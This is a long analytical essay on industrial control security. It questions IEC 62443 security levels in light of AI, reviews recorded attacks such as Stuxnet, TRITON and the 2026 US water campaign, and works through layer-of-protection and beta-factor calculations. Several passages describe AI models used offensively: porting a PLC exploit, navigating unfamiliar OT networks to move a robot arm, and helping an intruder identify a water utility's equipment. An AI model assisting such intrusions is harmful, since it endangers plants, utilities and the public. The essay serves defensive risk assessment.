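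An attacker who uses AI could be rated level 2, since PLCnext's description of that level already includes attacks run with automated tools, and AI is arguably one more such tool. But then "simple means" covers whatever the latest AI model can produce, and level 2 attackers become more dangerous with each release while the list of level 2 defences stays the same. The attacker could instead be rated by their highest attribute, which would make them level 3 and the owner's target too low. The owner has a problem under either rating, so the argument does not depend on which one is used.

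This drift began before AI. A guide from ISASecure, which certifies products to the series, says that attackers' means, resources, skills and motivation have all "significantly increased" over two decades. These four attributes define the security levels.

A more serious problem is that an attacker's skill alone doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds. In practice, a level is a list of technical requirements, and some of them work equally well against everybody. According to *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024), a level 2 component can verify where a message came from and protects its test interfaces from misuse. A sound check of a message's origin rejects a false message from an expert as readily as one from a beginner, but if the check has a flaw, the attacker's ability to find it matters a great deal. The levels are qualitative, as Microchip notes, so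 they don't include a figure for how often a level 3 attacker would get through a level 2 zone.

### Does AI supply industrial skills?

Tests can settle only one claim in the argument, the one about AI. Researchers at the security company Forescout already had a working attack on one PLC, and they successfully used AI to adapt it to a similar model. The final stage took one session of 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in usage fees. Kovacs (2026) reported the result on 1 September in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*.

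That price is well within level 2's "low resources", although it excludes earlier failed sessions and the researchers' time. But the skill was not generic. The researchers steered the AI out of dead ends, corrected its false leads and supplied technical context that it lacked. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have finished sooner and for less money without AI. The test therefore shows what people with level 3 skills can do with AI, but is weak evidence about people with level 2 skills.

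Two other results of the test matter for safety. Once the AI had solved the problem specific to that controller, it produced two working variants of the attack in 12 minutes, so getting in was harder than changing what the attack did afterwards. When the researchers later tried to extend the attack, the AI's code permanently destroyed the controller.

The test also used a generally available model, Claude Opus 4.6. Forescout notes that more capable systems, such as Anthropic's Mythos, are already finding vulnerabilities at scale, so the test result is better read as a lower bound on what AI could do in late 2026.

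A test that the consulting firm Booz Allen published in October bears more directly on skill. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models in an isolated laboratory found their way through unfamiliar industrial systems and adapted when something blocked them. They met every objective in eight scenarios, and went from a breach at the network's perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes. The equipment they moved included a robot arm, according to the Japanese trade report *AIエージェント、工場の制御システムへ約16分で到達* (三村, 2026).

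Finding a way through an unfamiliar industrial network is much of what "skills specific to industrial control" means. Speed also matters. The seven foundational requirements include "timely response to events", but the security level definitions do not mention time.

However, a perfect score shows only that the models could complete these scenarios, not how much harder a scenario they could handle. Even if Booz Allen had drawn the eight scenarios at random from real plants, models with a true success rate of only 69% would complete all eight about one time in twenty. In fact, the firm chose the equipment, the layout and the objectives. Moving a robot arm shows that the models could control equipment, but not that they could defeat a separate SIS or get past a relief valve that has no software in it.

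Both firms also benefit when readers are alarmed. Forescout's write-up leads into its own framework for automated defence. Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 industrial security assessments, and in September Booz Allen (2026) launched a product to defend against AI attackers alongside a report on the threat they pose. This is a reason to discount the firms' framing more than their measurements, since Forescout published several details that make its own result less frightening.

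### Attackers already using AI

On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were probing controllers in the United States with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The most heavily targeted sectors included energy, water and chemicals. The targeted models included safety controllers, the kind of device that could serve as the reactor's logic solver.

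The agencies concluded that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools. This is almost the same as the claim that AI supplies industrial skills, and the agencies have no product to sell. They do not say how they know that AI wrote the scripts, or how skilled the people behind them were.

The attackers used their new tools in fairly ordinary ways. They looked for controllers exposed to the internet, and relied on known vulnerabilities and on passwords that nobody had set or changed. The agencies judged that the activity was probably preparation for later disruption, and reported no physical damage. Properly installed level 2 defences ought to stop much of this. Many of the exposed controllers had presumably never achieved level 2, regardless of the target their owners had set.

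Experts interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) mostly agree on the direction of change. Samuel Linares of the consultancy Accenture thinks AI can guide somebody who knows nothing about industrial systems into doing "very dangerous things". Doc McConnell, formerly of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, mainly expects more and faster attacks of the usual kind, because much of what has happened in industry so far "does not require anything particularly novel". Forescout draws a similar lesson from the recent attacks on US water systems, which are described in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026).

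Estimates of the money and time an attack takes differ widely. Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint told Alspach that an attack on a one-off target might now take "$3 and three minutes". Forescout's measured figures were more than 170 times higher for both. The tasks differ, and Wieczorek was probably speaking loosely, but an owner who based a security target on his figure would set a very different one from an owner who used Forescout's.

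The clearest real case in Alspach's article is an attack on a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. An intruder broke into the utility's office network in January 2026, then used Claude to investigate the rest of its systems. According to the security company Dragos, the AI identified an industrial gateway and a management platform for industrial equipment, then researched ways to break into them. Recognising such equipment used to require someone familiar with it.

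The evidence supports only a narrower version of the argument. AI now makes it easy to learn about industrial products and networks, such as what a device is, which of its flaws are public and how to communicate with it. Nobody has yet shown that a beginner with AI can do everything a level 3 attacker can. But if an owner chose a level 2 target because the equipment is obscure, most of that justification is gone.

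### Three replies

Some engineers would answer that an attacker who understands the controllers may still not understand the process they control. To burst the reactor, an attacker has to know that the relief valve is too small for the worst case, that the cooling must fail as well, and how long to hold the shutoff valve open. In its summary of Dragos's review of 2025, the training organisation SANS describes attackers who put effort into learning how industrial sites work, often months before they acted. That effort suggests that process knowledge is hard to get.

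The need to understand the process protects plants less than it seems to. Much of that knowledge is written down, and the most useful document is probably the plant's own hazard analysis. An intruder who copies it from the office network can ask an AI system to explain it. Attackers who don't understand the process can also do damage, as Forescout's ruined controller shows. A clumsy attacker could cause an accident by destroying the controller that runs the reactor's cooling just after a shutdown.

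Security levels specify defences and do not forecast how often anyone will attack. A product certified to capability level 2 does what its certificate states, however many skilled attackers there are, and IEC (2019) describes its requirements as covering capability rather than targets. But an owner chooses a target level through a risk assessment that includes the likelihood of attack. If AI changes that likelihood, level 2 can become the wrong choice even though its definition is still sound.

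The last reply is that AI gives defenders the same help. Wieczorek gives the example of a system of which only 12 exist worldwide. No company would have developed protection for it before, but AI makes tailored protection affordable. Anthropic describes a simulation from summer 2025 in which its model reconstructed an attack for defenders to study. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks.

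That saving is real, but it comes from an AI system carrying out an attack quickly. When one of its prepared tools failed, the model found another known technique, an ability just as useful to an intruder. Mistakes also do much less harm to the attacker than to the defender. An attacker who wrecks a controller may lose access and reveal the intrusion, but can move on to another plant, while a defender who wrecks one has caused the damage they were trying to prevent. Forescout therefore advises keeping human experts in charge of safety-critical decisions, but acknowledges that defences which wait for human approval at every step may not keep up. AI's help to defenders may well offset its help to attackers at a large company with its own security staff, but probably not at a small water utility that has nobody to use it.

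### Changing the targets or changing the scale

Owners could raise their targets, starting with zones that contain safety equipment, but the installed equipment limits what this would achieve. In 2024, the paper on level 2 as a minimum still had to argue that off-the-shelf components should reach even that level. Setting a level 3 target for an older logic solver would not raise the level it achieves.

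It would be more practical to raise only the foundational requirements that work regardless of the attacker's skill. For the reactor, the owner could set restricted data flow at level 3 and replace the data link with a one-way device that lets readings out of the SIS but physically cannot carry anything back. The US agencies' August advisory recommends one-way gateways for some connections. Even an attacker with unlimited skill could not reach the SIS through the reactor's link, although the engineers' laptop would remain a way in. The drawback is that operators could no longer send the SIS anything from their ordinary screens, including a legitimate reset.

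A deeper change would take skill out of the definitions and describe what the attacker can do. The wording below is an illustration and does not come from the standards committee:

At Level 2, the zone withstands an attacker who can use any published vulnerability in any device they can reach. At Level 3, it also withstands an attacker who can find and use one unpublished vulnerability in any such device.

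This separates two questions that the present definitions combine: what attack the defences must survive, and how many people could mount it. AI is changing the answer to the second very quickly, but a designer can work on the first without knowing that answer. However, the committee would have to match the existing lists of requirements to the new descriptions, and manufacturers would want to know what their certificates now meant. Settling both could take years. Owners would also find it harder to explain the levels to managers in budget meetings, because "organised crime" is easier to understand than "one unpublished vulnerability".

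Dating every assessment takes much less work. IEC 62443-3-2 already requires owners to document the threats facing the system, including emerging ones. They could add the date and the assumption about attackers' skill behind the target, since a bare "level 2" records neither. An entry might read, "As of March 2022, we assume that nobody without industrial training can adapt an attack to this logic solver." Anyone who read that after the Forescout test would know that the assumption needed another look.

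People who maintain similar scales seem to expect to regrade them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Critical Effect Full Agenda* (2026) lists a June talk on the first "tiering rollover" of EMB3D, a catalogue of threats to embedded devices. The talk's subtitle is "Meeting the Anthropic Mythos Moment".

Putting a date on an assessment does not stop an attack, and an owner can ignore an old date. The date works best with a rule that names the events that reopen an assessment, because a reviewer then knows which events to look for in the news. For a small utility, the extra work takes perhaps an hour, mostly to find out what assumptions the target security level was based on.

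## What recorded attacks did to control and safety systems

Real attacks are better evidence of what happens in a working plant than laboratory tests on a controller, but only a handful have a detailed public record. The table covers six of them. In it, a "previously unknown" flaw is one the manufacturer did not know about when the attackers used it.

| Date | Target | Physical effect | Previously unknown flaws used |
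|---|---|---|---|
| About 2007 to 2010 | Uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran (Stuxnet) | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges broken | Yes |
| 23 December 2015 | Three electricity distributors in Ukraine | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | None known |
| 17 December 2016 | Transmission substation near Kyiv | Part of the city without power for about an hour | None known |
| June and August 2017 | Refinery in Saudi Arabia (TRITON) | Two unplanned shutdowns | Yes |
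| 29 December 2025 | Wind farms, solar farms and a heat and power plant in Poland | No loss of electricity or heat | None known |
| July and August 2026 | Water and wastewater utilities in the United States | Loss of pressure, flooding, boil-water notices | None known |

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged the centrifuges at Natanz, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it. Ralph Langner, a control system security consultant, describes two versions in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). The later and better-known version changed the centrifuges' speed. The earlier one attacked the system that protected them from leaks and excess pressure. It closed valves to raise the pressure while showing operators a recording of normal readings. The equivalent at the reactor would be a screen that still showed 70 bar as the vessel passed 85.

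No safeguard at Natanz is known to have stopped the attack. Langner thinks the attackers themselves limited the damage, because they wanted the centrifuges to wear out without anyone working out why.

The security company Symantec traced work on Stuxnet back to November 2005, about four years before centrifuges began to fail in large numbers. The attackers used four previously unknown Windows flaws to take over ordinary computers and spread the software as far as the engineers' machines. Beyond that, they relied on detailed knowledge of the centrifuges, and *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the software on similar centrifuges. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, though neither has acknowledged it.

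### The Ukrainian power cuts

In December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations run by Ukrainian power companies. They had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months and had stolen employees' passwords, so they did not need a previously unknown software flaw. Crews restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The attackers had also wrecked equipment that linked the substations to the control rooms, so the companies lacked some remote control long after power returned.

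A year later, attackers used software that automatically opened the breakers at a single substation, and staff again restored power by hand. Joe Slowik of Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had wanted much more than an hour's outage. They also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault. If this had worked, the crews would have switched the lines back on without protection, and a fault could then have destroyed equipment. The attempt failed because of a programming mistake in the attackers' software. The flaw they tried to exploit was public, and the manufacturer had issued a fix more than a year earlier.

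If Slowik is right, the attackers' plan for 2016 made use of the same kind of manual recovery that had limited the harm in 2015. Restarting by hand is only safe if somebody first checks that the protection still works.

In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over both attacks.

### TRITON, an attack on a safety system

TRITON is the clearest known case of attackers tampering with a SIS. In 2017 they installed malicious software on safety controllers at the Saudi refinery. According to the US indictment, they designed it to stop the safety systems from working while everything appeared normal. That would have deliberately caused a dangerous hidden failure.

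The refinery instead had an unplanned shutdown in June, which staff put down to faulty equipment. A second shutdown in August led to an investigation that found the intruders. The security company FireEye, which investigated, explained that the controllers had redundant processors that checked one another's program. The attackers' changes failed this check, which engineers had built to catch random hardware failures, and the controllers brought the process to its safe state.

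That was partly luck, because the attackers had made a mistake that more testing might have prevented. They had time to test, since FireEye later found that they had been in the company's networks for almost a year before they reached the computer used to program the SIS. A physical key on the controllers could have blocked changes to the program, but staff had left it in the position that allowed them. The attackers also used a previously unknown flaw in the controllers' firmware, which the manufacturer confirmed in January 2018.

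In October 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian research institute, known by its Russian initials TsNIIKhM, for building the tools used in the attack. In March 2022 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, which it described as affiliated with the Russian defence ministry. On the same day, the department announced a separate case against three officers of the FSB, Russia's security service. Neither case involves the GRU officers charged over the Ukrainian attacks. No court has tried the charges against Gladkikh.

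### Poland, December 2025

The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes attacks on 29 December 2025 whose aim was purely destructive. In freezing weather, the attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers.

At the farms, the attackers damaged the equipment that connects each site to the grid operator. The operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept generating because they did not need the link. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to stop generation, but that losing every affected farm would not have destabilised the national grid at the time. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program meant to erase the plant's computers. The attackers had been stealing information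 from that plant since March.

The attackers got in through remote-access equipment that was exposed to the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. Some of the industrial devices still had their default passwords.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure matched that of a group others have linked to the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed to the GRU group behind the Ukrainian power cuts. CERT Polska also suspected that a language model had written part of the data-erasing program used against the manufacturing company. That code was routine, and the attackers are not known to have used AI to reach or understand the energy sites.

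### The American water campaign

Attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026, the state's IT agency said in a statement (Vicens, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*, 2026). By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents (FBI and EPA, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*, 2026). On 4 August, Axios put the number of states at a dozen or more (*Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states*, 2026). CISA later counted over 100 exposed systems that attackers had targeted in July (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026).

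Some of these figures are counts of states and others are counts of individual systems. Minnesota's total includes many systems where the attackers interfered with the monitoring equipment but the water kept flowing. Even so, Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, said he could not recall operations being affected at so many targets at once.

The attackers reached PLCs directly accessible from the internet, then locked the operators out and cut the controllers off from the network. At some sites, staff only lost the ability to monitor their equipment. At others, the equipment stopped working, and the FBI and EPA list loss of pressure and flooding among the effects.

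Loss of pressure is a safety problem because untreated groundwater can seep into a cracked water main if the pressure inside falls far enough. At normal pressure, water leaks out through the cracks instead. On 30 July, CISA (2026) said the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

The best-documented case comes from Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, where a water operator found one Monday morning that a pump had stopped. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes how crews took the treatment plant offline, asked residents to save water, and restored the flow within a couple of hours by controlling the pump manually. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) gives the recovery time as 90 minutes and says that staff restored a backup. Nobody lost their supply, because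 the town's water tower usually holds enough for two days.

Plymouth, also in Minnesota, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. Staff disconnected them and ran the sites by hand. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, all of which kept operating safely. Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed overnight. Lyngaas reports in *Why US water systems are vulnerable to foreign cyberattacks* that state and local officials found no harm to drinking water safety.

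### What limited the harm

According to the FBI and EPA, the damage at each utility depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, credits manual operation and backup water with preventing severe effects such as flooding. That claim is too strong, because victims reported flooding to the FBI, but manual operation clearly kept many of the incidents small.

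Manual operation worked in Braham because the tower gave the staff two days and they needed about two hours. The reactor has no such reserve. If its cooling fails during a reaction, the operators may have minutes, and someone who has to find and turn the right valve by hand could easily be too late. Manual operation is therefore much better evidence of safety for a water tower than for a chemical works.

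The public record does not fully explain why pumps stopped. *NO EXPLOIT REQUIRED*, by the pseudonymous analyst cyberwarrior76 (2026), points out that a controller normally keeps running its program when it loses its network connection or somebody changes its password. The analyst suggests that the attackers may have halted some controllers or altered the programs, or that some utilities may have had pumps set up to stop whenever they lost contact with the rest of the network.

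There is some evidence that attackers altered programs, since at least one organisation told the FBI that it had found unexpected changes at several sites. A utility in that position could reset its passwords, see the pumps running again and still have the attackers' program in its controllers. The third explanation is the analyst's inference, but it would matter to safety engineers even if there were no more attacks, because a pump that depends on a network link will also stop when the phone company has an outage. The Polish wind farms kept working without their link, as a designer would want the pumps to do.

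### The same contractor at many sites

The attackers may not have needed a large and capable team to hit more than 30 systems in two days. According to the FBI and EPA, outside contractors had given several of the victims similar network setups, which may have let the attackers repeat one success at many utilities.

Small utilities rarely design their own controls. According to cyberwarrior76, a regional contractor keeps costs down by installing the same model of controller with the same remote access for every customer. If that is what happened, an attacker who knew how to get into one site could get into the others with little extra effort. It would also be a common-cause failure across otherwise unconnected utilities. The federal notice says only that the similarities "may" have helped, and no agency has published how many victims shared a contractor.

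Contractors can also create connections that the owner doesn't know about. CISA warned that the targets included cellular modems that vendors or contractors had installed and that might not appear in the utility's records or routine scans. It told even utilities with mature security to check for them.

### Who was responsible, and whether AI helped

Iran is the main suspect. US intelligence agencies assessed that it was likely behind the Minnesota attacks, according to several unnamed officials cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). President Trump said he did not think it was an Iranian attack. McLaughlin reported on 12 August that the government had not formally blamed anyone. Two weeks later, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*, still called the campaign "suspected Iranian-affiliated".

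Sources also conflict on whether anyone claimed responsibility. CSIS says that CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, did, while McLaughlin found that neither the group nor the Iranian government had. A claim would not prove who was responsible, because such groups exaggerate. In July a pro-Russian group claimed to have interfered with pumps in Ontario, but LevelBlue's *Review of the July 2026 Cyberattacks Against U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2026) found no public confirmation of the interference.

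US agencies have formally attributed a separate campaign to attackers affiliated with Iran. It began by March 2026 and hit water, energy and local government. The two campaigns look alike, but the July notice named different controllers, so the security company LevelBlue treats Iranian responsibility for the July attacks as only a credible hypothesis.

The earlier campaign is more worrying for plant safety. According to LevelBlue's summary of the federal findings, attackers disabled critical alarms and shutdown logic. At one site they overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits, while everything downstream still appeared normal. Stuxnet did something similar at Natanz, but it took years to develop, and no project of that length has come to light behind this campaign.

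No public evidence shows that the July attackers used AI. The FBI and CISA notices of 30 July do not mention it. On 19 August, NSA and other agencies warned about AI-generated scripts, but that warning concerned a different manufacturer's controllers. Nothing the July attackers did required AI, though they may have used it to find exposed devices or choose targets.

### Was finding flaws the hard part?

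In four of the six cases, the attackers relied on stolen or factory passwords, exposed connections, or a flaw the manufacturer had already fixed. They are not known to have used any previously unknown flaw in those cases. CSIS calls the July campaign neither well planned nor sophisticated. John Israel, Minnesota's chief information security officer, told CNN that the attackers would keep checking for unsecured systems across the country.

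This suggests that a shortage of unknown flaws has not been the main limit on attackers. If a water utility's controller is on the internet and accepts commands from anyone, finding or fixing a new flaw in its firmware changes the danger little, so the owner should first disconnect the controller from the internet.

Stuxnet and TRITON, the two exceptions, complicate this argument because both used unknown flaws and targeted protection systems. The reason may be that owners usually guard a SIS better than a pump controller, so attackers run out of easy ways in. If so, faster discovery of flaws would help attackers most against the equipment that prevents the worst accidents. Two cases cannot establish that, and two other attacks count against it. In the campaign that began by March 2026, attackers tampered with shutdown logic through poorly configured controllers, and the 2016 attack on the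 protective relays relied on a public flaw.

Software flaws will also matter more as owners close the easy routes into their systems. If every American water utility took its controllers off the internet next year, attackers would have to get through firewalls and remote-access gateways, using either valid passwords or flaws in that equipment. AI that finds such flaws quickly would then be much more useful to them than it was in July.

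A lack of knowledge about the process probably held attackers back more than a lack of software flaws did. The Natanz attackers needed years of work on the centrifuges themselves, and the TRITON attackers spent months in the refinery's networks and still triggered two shutdowns by accident. But such knowledge can leak. In a breach unconnected with the July campaign, criminals published nearly 850,000 files from a small maker of water-plant controllers, including product diagrams. A security researcher told Reuters that the leak did not mean any water system had been compromised, but that the files could help attackers in the long run.

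### Why the record may mislead

Six cases in nearly two decades are a small sample, and they are unusual because investigators examined them closely. Many attacks probably look like breakdowns. According to cyberwarrior76, a utility in Georgia listed its night-time failure as an ordinary pump fault for seven days before anyone connected it with the campaign. Even then, the utility said only that unauthorised activity "may" have caused or contributed to the failure. The Saudi refinery also mistook an attack for an ordinary fault in June 2017, and the attackers stayed in its systems until the second shutdown.

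The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, and most of the small ones have no equipment for detecting intruders. At least one city learned it had been attacked only when a federal agency called. The known victims therefore overrepresent utilities that had some way of finding out they had been attacked.

Under-reporting could also distort the finding about unknown flaws. Suppose 50 attacks use simple methods and 50 use unknown flaws. If victims discover 80% of the simple attacks and 20% of the others, the public record will contain 40 simple attacks and 10 that used unknown flaws. A reader would conclude that attackers rarely need such flaws, even though half the attacks used one. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but an attacker who locks the operators out is easier to notice than one who changes nothing visible.

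The record of physical effects also leaves out attackers who have not caused any yet. US officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China that hides in the networks of American utilities, possibly to disrupt them in a future conflict. McLaughlin cites the group as a reason to expect later attacks that are harder to detect and recover from.

Four of the six cases also happened before AI systems could do much to help an attacker. Of the two recent ones, the Polish case includes one piece of code suspected of involving AI, and there is no evidence either way for the water campaign. The record is therefore good evidence that exposed controllers and weak passwords are dangerous now, but a poor guide to what attackers will do once they can find an unknown flaw for a few hundred dollars.

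## Likelihood and independence in hazard analysis

Layer of protection analysis produces a single figure, the expected number of accidents per year. Six recorded attacks are a poor basis for accounting for attacks in that figure, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that no attack will ever succeed. The method works well for pumps and valves, but its arithmetic shows why attacks are harder to include.

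### Why the analysis multiplies

Suppose the reactor's cooling pump stops once every ten years. (All the reactor's figures here are invented.) The control system should then cut the feed, but it fails to one time in ten, which is the lowest failure rate analysts may normally assume for it. The SIS fails one time in a hundred, and so does the relief valve, which in this example is large enough for the worst case.

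Over a million years of operation, the pump would stop 100,000 times. The control system would miss 10,000 of those occasions, the SIS would miss 100 of the 10,000, and the relief valve would fail in one of the 100. The vessel would burst once in a million years, and multiplying the four figures gives the same answer:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year

If the company tolerates one burst vessel in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 a year, the reactor passes with a factor of ten to spare.

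The calculation requires stable failure frequencies. The pump's figure comes from records of similar pumps, and a pump installed this year will wear out much as they did. The calculation also requires the protection layers to fail independently. The SIS must work in 99 of every 100 cases in which the control system has already failed, and a general success rate of 99% guarantees that only if the two failures are unrelated.

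*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) suggests that this simplicity is a key reason why industry adopted the method so widely. It also argues that cyberattacks break the independence between the control system and the SIS. Treating their physical failures as independent is reasonable because plants usually keep the two systems' sensors, computers and valves separate, but a data link still connects the systems.

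### When one intrusion defeats several layers

Now suppose an intruder stops the cooling, blocks the control system's response and disables the SIS. Only the relief valve remains. If this happens once a century, the expected frequency of a burst vessel is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

That is a hundred times the figure for pump failures and ten times what the company tolerates. Buying a better SIS would not help, because cutting its failure probability from 0.01 to 0.001 would make the accidental route ten times less likely but leave the intruder's route at 0.0001. For the intruder's route to be no worse than the accidental one, such intrusions would have to be rarer than once in 10,000 years, and no owner has evidence that they are.

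This example makes the severe assumption that the intruder succeeds at everything. Even if only one in five of these intrusions also disabled the SIS, the result would be about 0.00002 a year, twenty times the accidental figure.

Ed Marszal, who runs the consultancy Kenexis, points out that attacking the SIS alone usually achieves "a whole lot of nothing". The attacker also has to create the dangerous condition, which generally means breaking into the control system. The need for a second break-in protects a plant when the two require separate work, but much less when one stolen password or one engineer's laptop gives access to both systems, or when the intruder can cross the data link. Tantawy and colleagues' equations reduce to ordinary multiplication if the link is absent or perfectly secure.

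Many plants have never done this second calculation. The engineering company aeSolutions (2019), which offers a cyber version of process hazard analysis, warned that one vulnerability could disable several protection layers. It added that ordinary hazard studies typically don't consider attacks as initiating events or assess how effective the defences against them are.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

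Safety engineers knew long before anyone worried about intruders that supposedly separate items can fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain such a failure by a root cause and a coupling factor. If a technician miscalibrates both pressure sensors on the reactor, the root cause is the mistake and the coupling factor is that the same person looks after both sensors. Their list of typical coupling factors includes the same hardware, procedures, maintenance staff and software.

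The usual way to put this into a calculation is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a channel's failures that also take out the other channels. Suppose the owner gives the reactor's shutoff function a second, identical channel, either of which can stop the feed. The function now fails only if both channels are down:

probability of failure on demand ≈ (λT)²/3 + βλT/2

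The first term covers separate failures. At time t after a proof test, each channel has a chance of about λt of having failed, so the chance for both is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval. The second term covers shared failures, and is the single-channel formula multiplied by β. (The full formula also multiplies λ in the first term by 1 − β. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, note that this factor is usually close to 1.)

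With the earlier values of λ = 0.000001 per hour and T = 8,760 hours, and β = 0.05, the terms are 0.000026 for independent failures and 0.00022 for shared failures, which add up to about 0.00024. Shared failures make up nine-tenths of the total, although only one failure in twenty is shared. The second channel makes the function about 18 times as dependable as one channel would be, compared with about 170 times if there were no shared failures.

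*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point about protective barriers in general. Redundant barriers are not necessarily independent, and a small common-cause term can dominate the result.

The answer therefore depends mostly on β, which engineers commonly take from a checklist. The IEC 61508 checklist has 37 questions, which cover eight kinds of defence, according to *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat. Rausand and Lundteigen report that, depending on the answers, a logic solver gets a β of 0.5% to 5% and a sensor or valve gets a β of 1% to 10%. They also report complaints that many questions are ambiguous and that the scores look arbitrary.

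Field data suggest that the usual values are too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They recommended values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, where the industry's data handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. Using their 12% for shutdown valves would raise the estimate for the two-channel function to 0.00055, more than twice the original. Their data include valves that failed together but were not redundant partners, so the comparison with the checklist is not exact.

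The field study left out logic solvers because the installations did not label these components well enough and recorded few relevant failures. As a result, the logic solver, which has the most software of any part of the safety function, has the least field evidence for its β.

### What the beta factor cannot cover

Suppose both channels use the same logic solver, and its firmware freezes when it receives a certain malformed message. An attacker who can send the message to one channel can probably send it to both. If the message reaches both, both freeze every time, whereas only one accidental failure in twenty affects both channels.

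Raising β to 1 would not solve the problem. The formula would then give about 0.0044, the figure for a single channel, which is still based on how fast parts wear out and would be the same however many flaws the firmware had. Adding a third identical channel would not help, because the attacker would only have to send the message once more.

The calculation also needs a term for the chance that an attacker has disabled both channels when the pressure rises. If that chance were 0.001, the total would be about 0.0012, and the function would drop from the SIL 3 range to SIL 2. Engineers cannot estimate this chance from maintenance records. Simply adding it to the other terms is also optimistic, because that treats the pressure rise as independent of the attack, and an attacker can choose to raise the pressure while the channels are down.

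The beta factor can still be right for the failures it is meant to cover. IEC's 2025 draft of the Part 6 guidance titles it as a method for "hardware-related" common-cause failures, so 0.00024 is not the whole chance that the function will fail.

### What the third edition adds

The third edition of IEC 61508-2, the part of the standard that covers hardware and the system as a whole, will have new requirements on common-cause failures in Annex E. IEC lists these requirements among the main changes in the final text. In IEC's 2025 draft, the annex is binding and covers how common-cause failures spread through a system's architecture, how to analyse them and what can initiate them. This is an improvement, because the checklist for β is only guidance.

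However, the new Part 2 excludes malicious action, as Part 1 does. A manufacturer will have to analyse accidental causes that two channels share, but can apparently leave out an attacker who uses one flaw in both. The draft describes its list of initiators as non-exhaustive, so a careful manufacturer could add that attacker.

The IEC draft of Part 5 comes closest to the reactor's problem. It illustrates common causes that link a plant's control system with its safety system. But Part 5 only gives examples of how to determine SILs, and following them is optional.

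### Many sites and several flaws

A layer analysis covers one plant, so it cannot show what happens if many plants rely on the same product. Suppose 200 plants use the reactor's original single-channel shutoff function. On average, a hidden hardware failure has disabled the function at about one of them at any moment. If such failures are independent, the chance that ten or more plants are without it at once is less than 1 in 30 million. An attacker who can reach all 200 plants and has a working attack on the logic solver could disable the function at every one of them in a day. Similar setups may have helped attackers repeat one successful attack across Minnesota's water systems.

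Each plant's analysis would look the same whether the attacks came singly or together. Suppose every plant suffers one intrusion a century, with a 1% chance that its relief valve then fails and a vessel bursts. If the intrusions are unconnected, the 200 plants will have an average of one burst vessel every 50 years. If a single campaign hits them all on one day each century, they will have an average of two burst vessels that day and none in the other years. The long-run average is the same, but in the second case the emergency services would typically face two disasters at once, while 200 plants need the same engineers and spare parts.

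Using products from different manufacturers helps, but less than it seems if flaws in several products are discovered at the same time, which can happen even when the products share no code. Suppose that in an ordinary month an attacker has a 1% chance of holding a usable flaw in the control system and, separately, a 1% chance of holding one in the SIS. One month in twenty, a large AI-assisted search raises both chances to 50%. Averaged over all months, each chance is about 3.5%, and multiplying them gives a 0.12% chance that the attacker can defeat both systems. The true figure is about 1.3%, roughly ten times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the months with a large search.

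### Estimating how often attacks succeed

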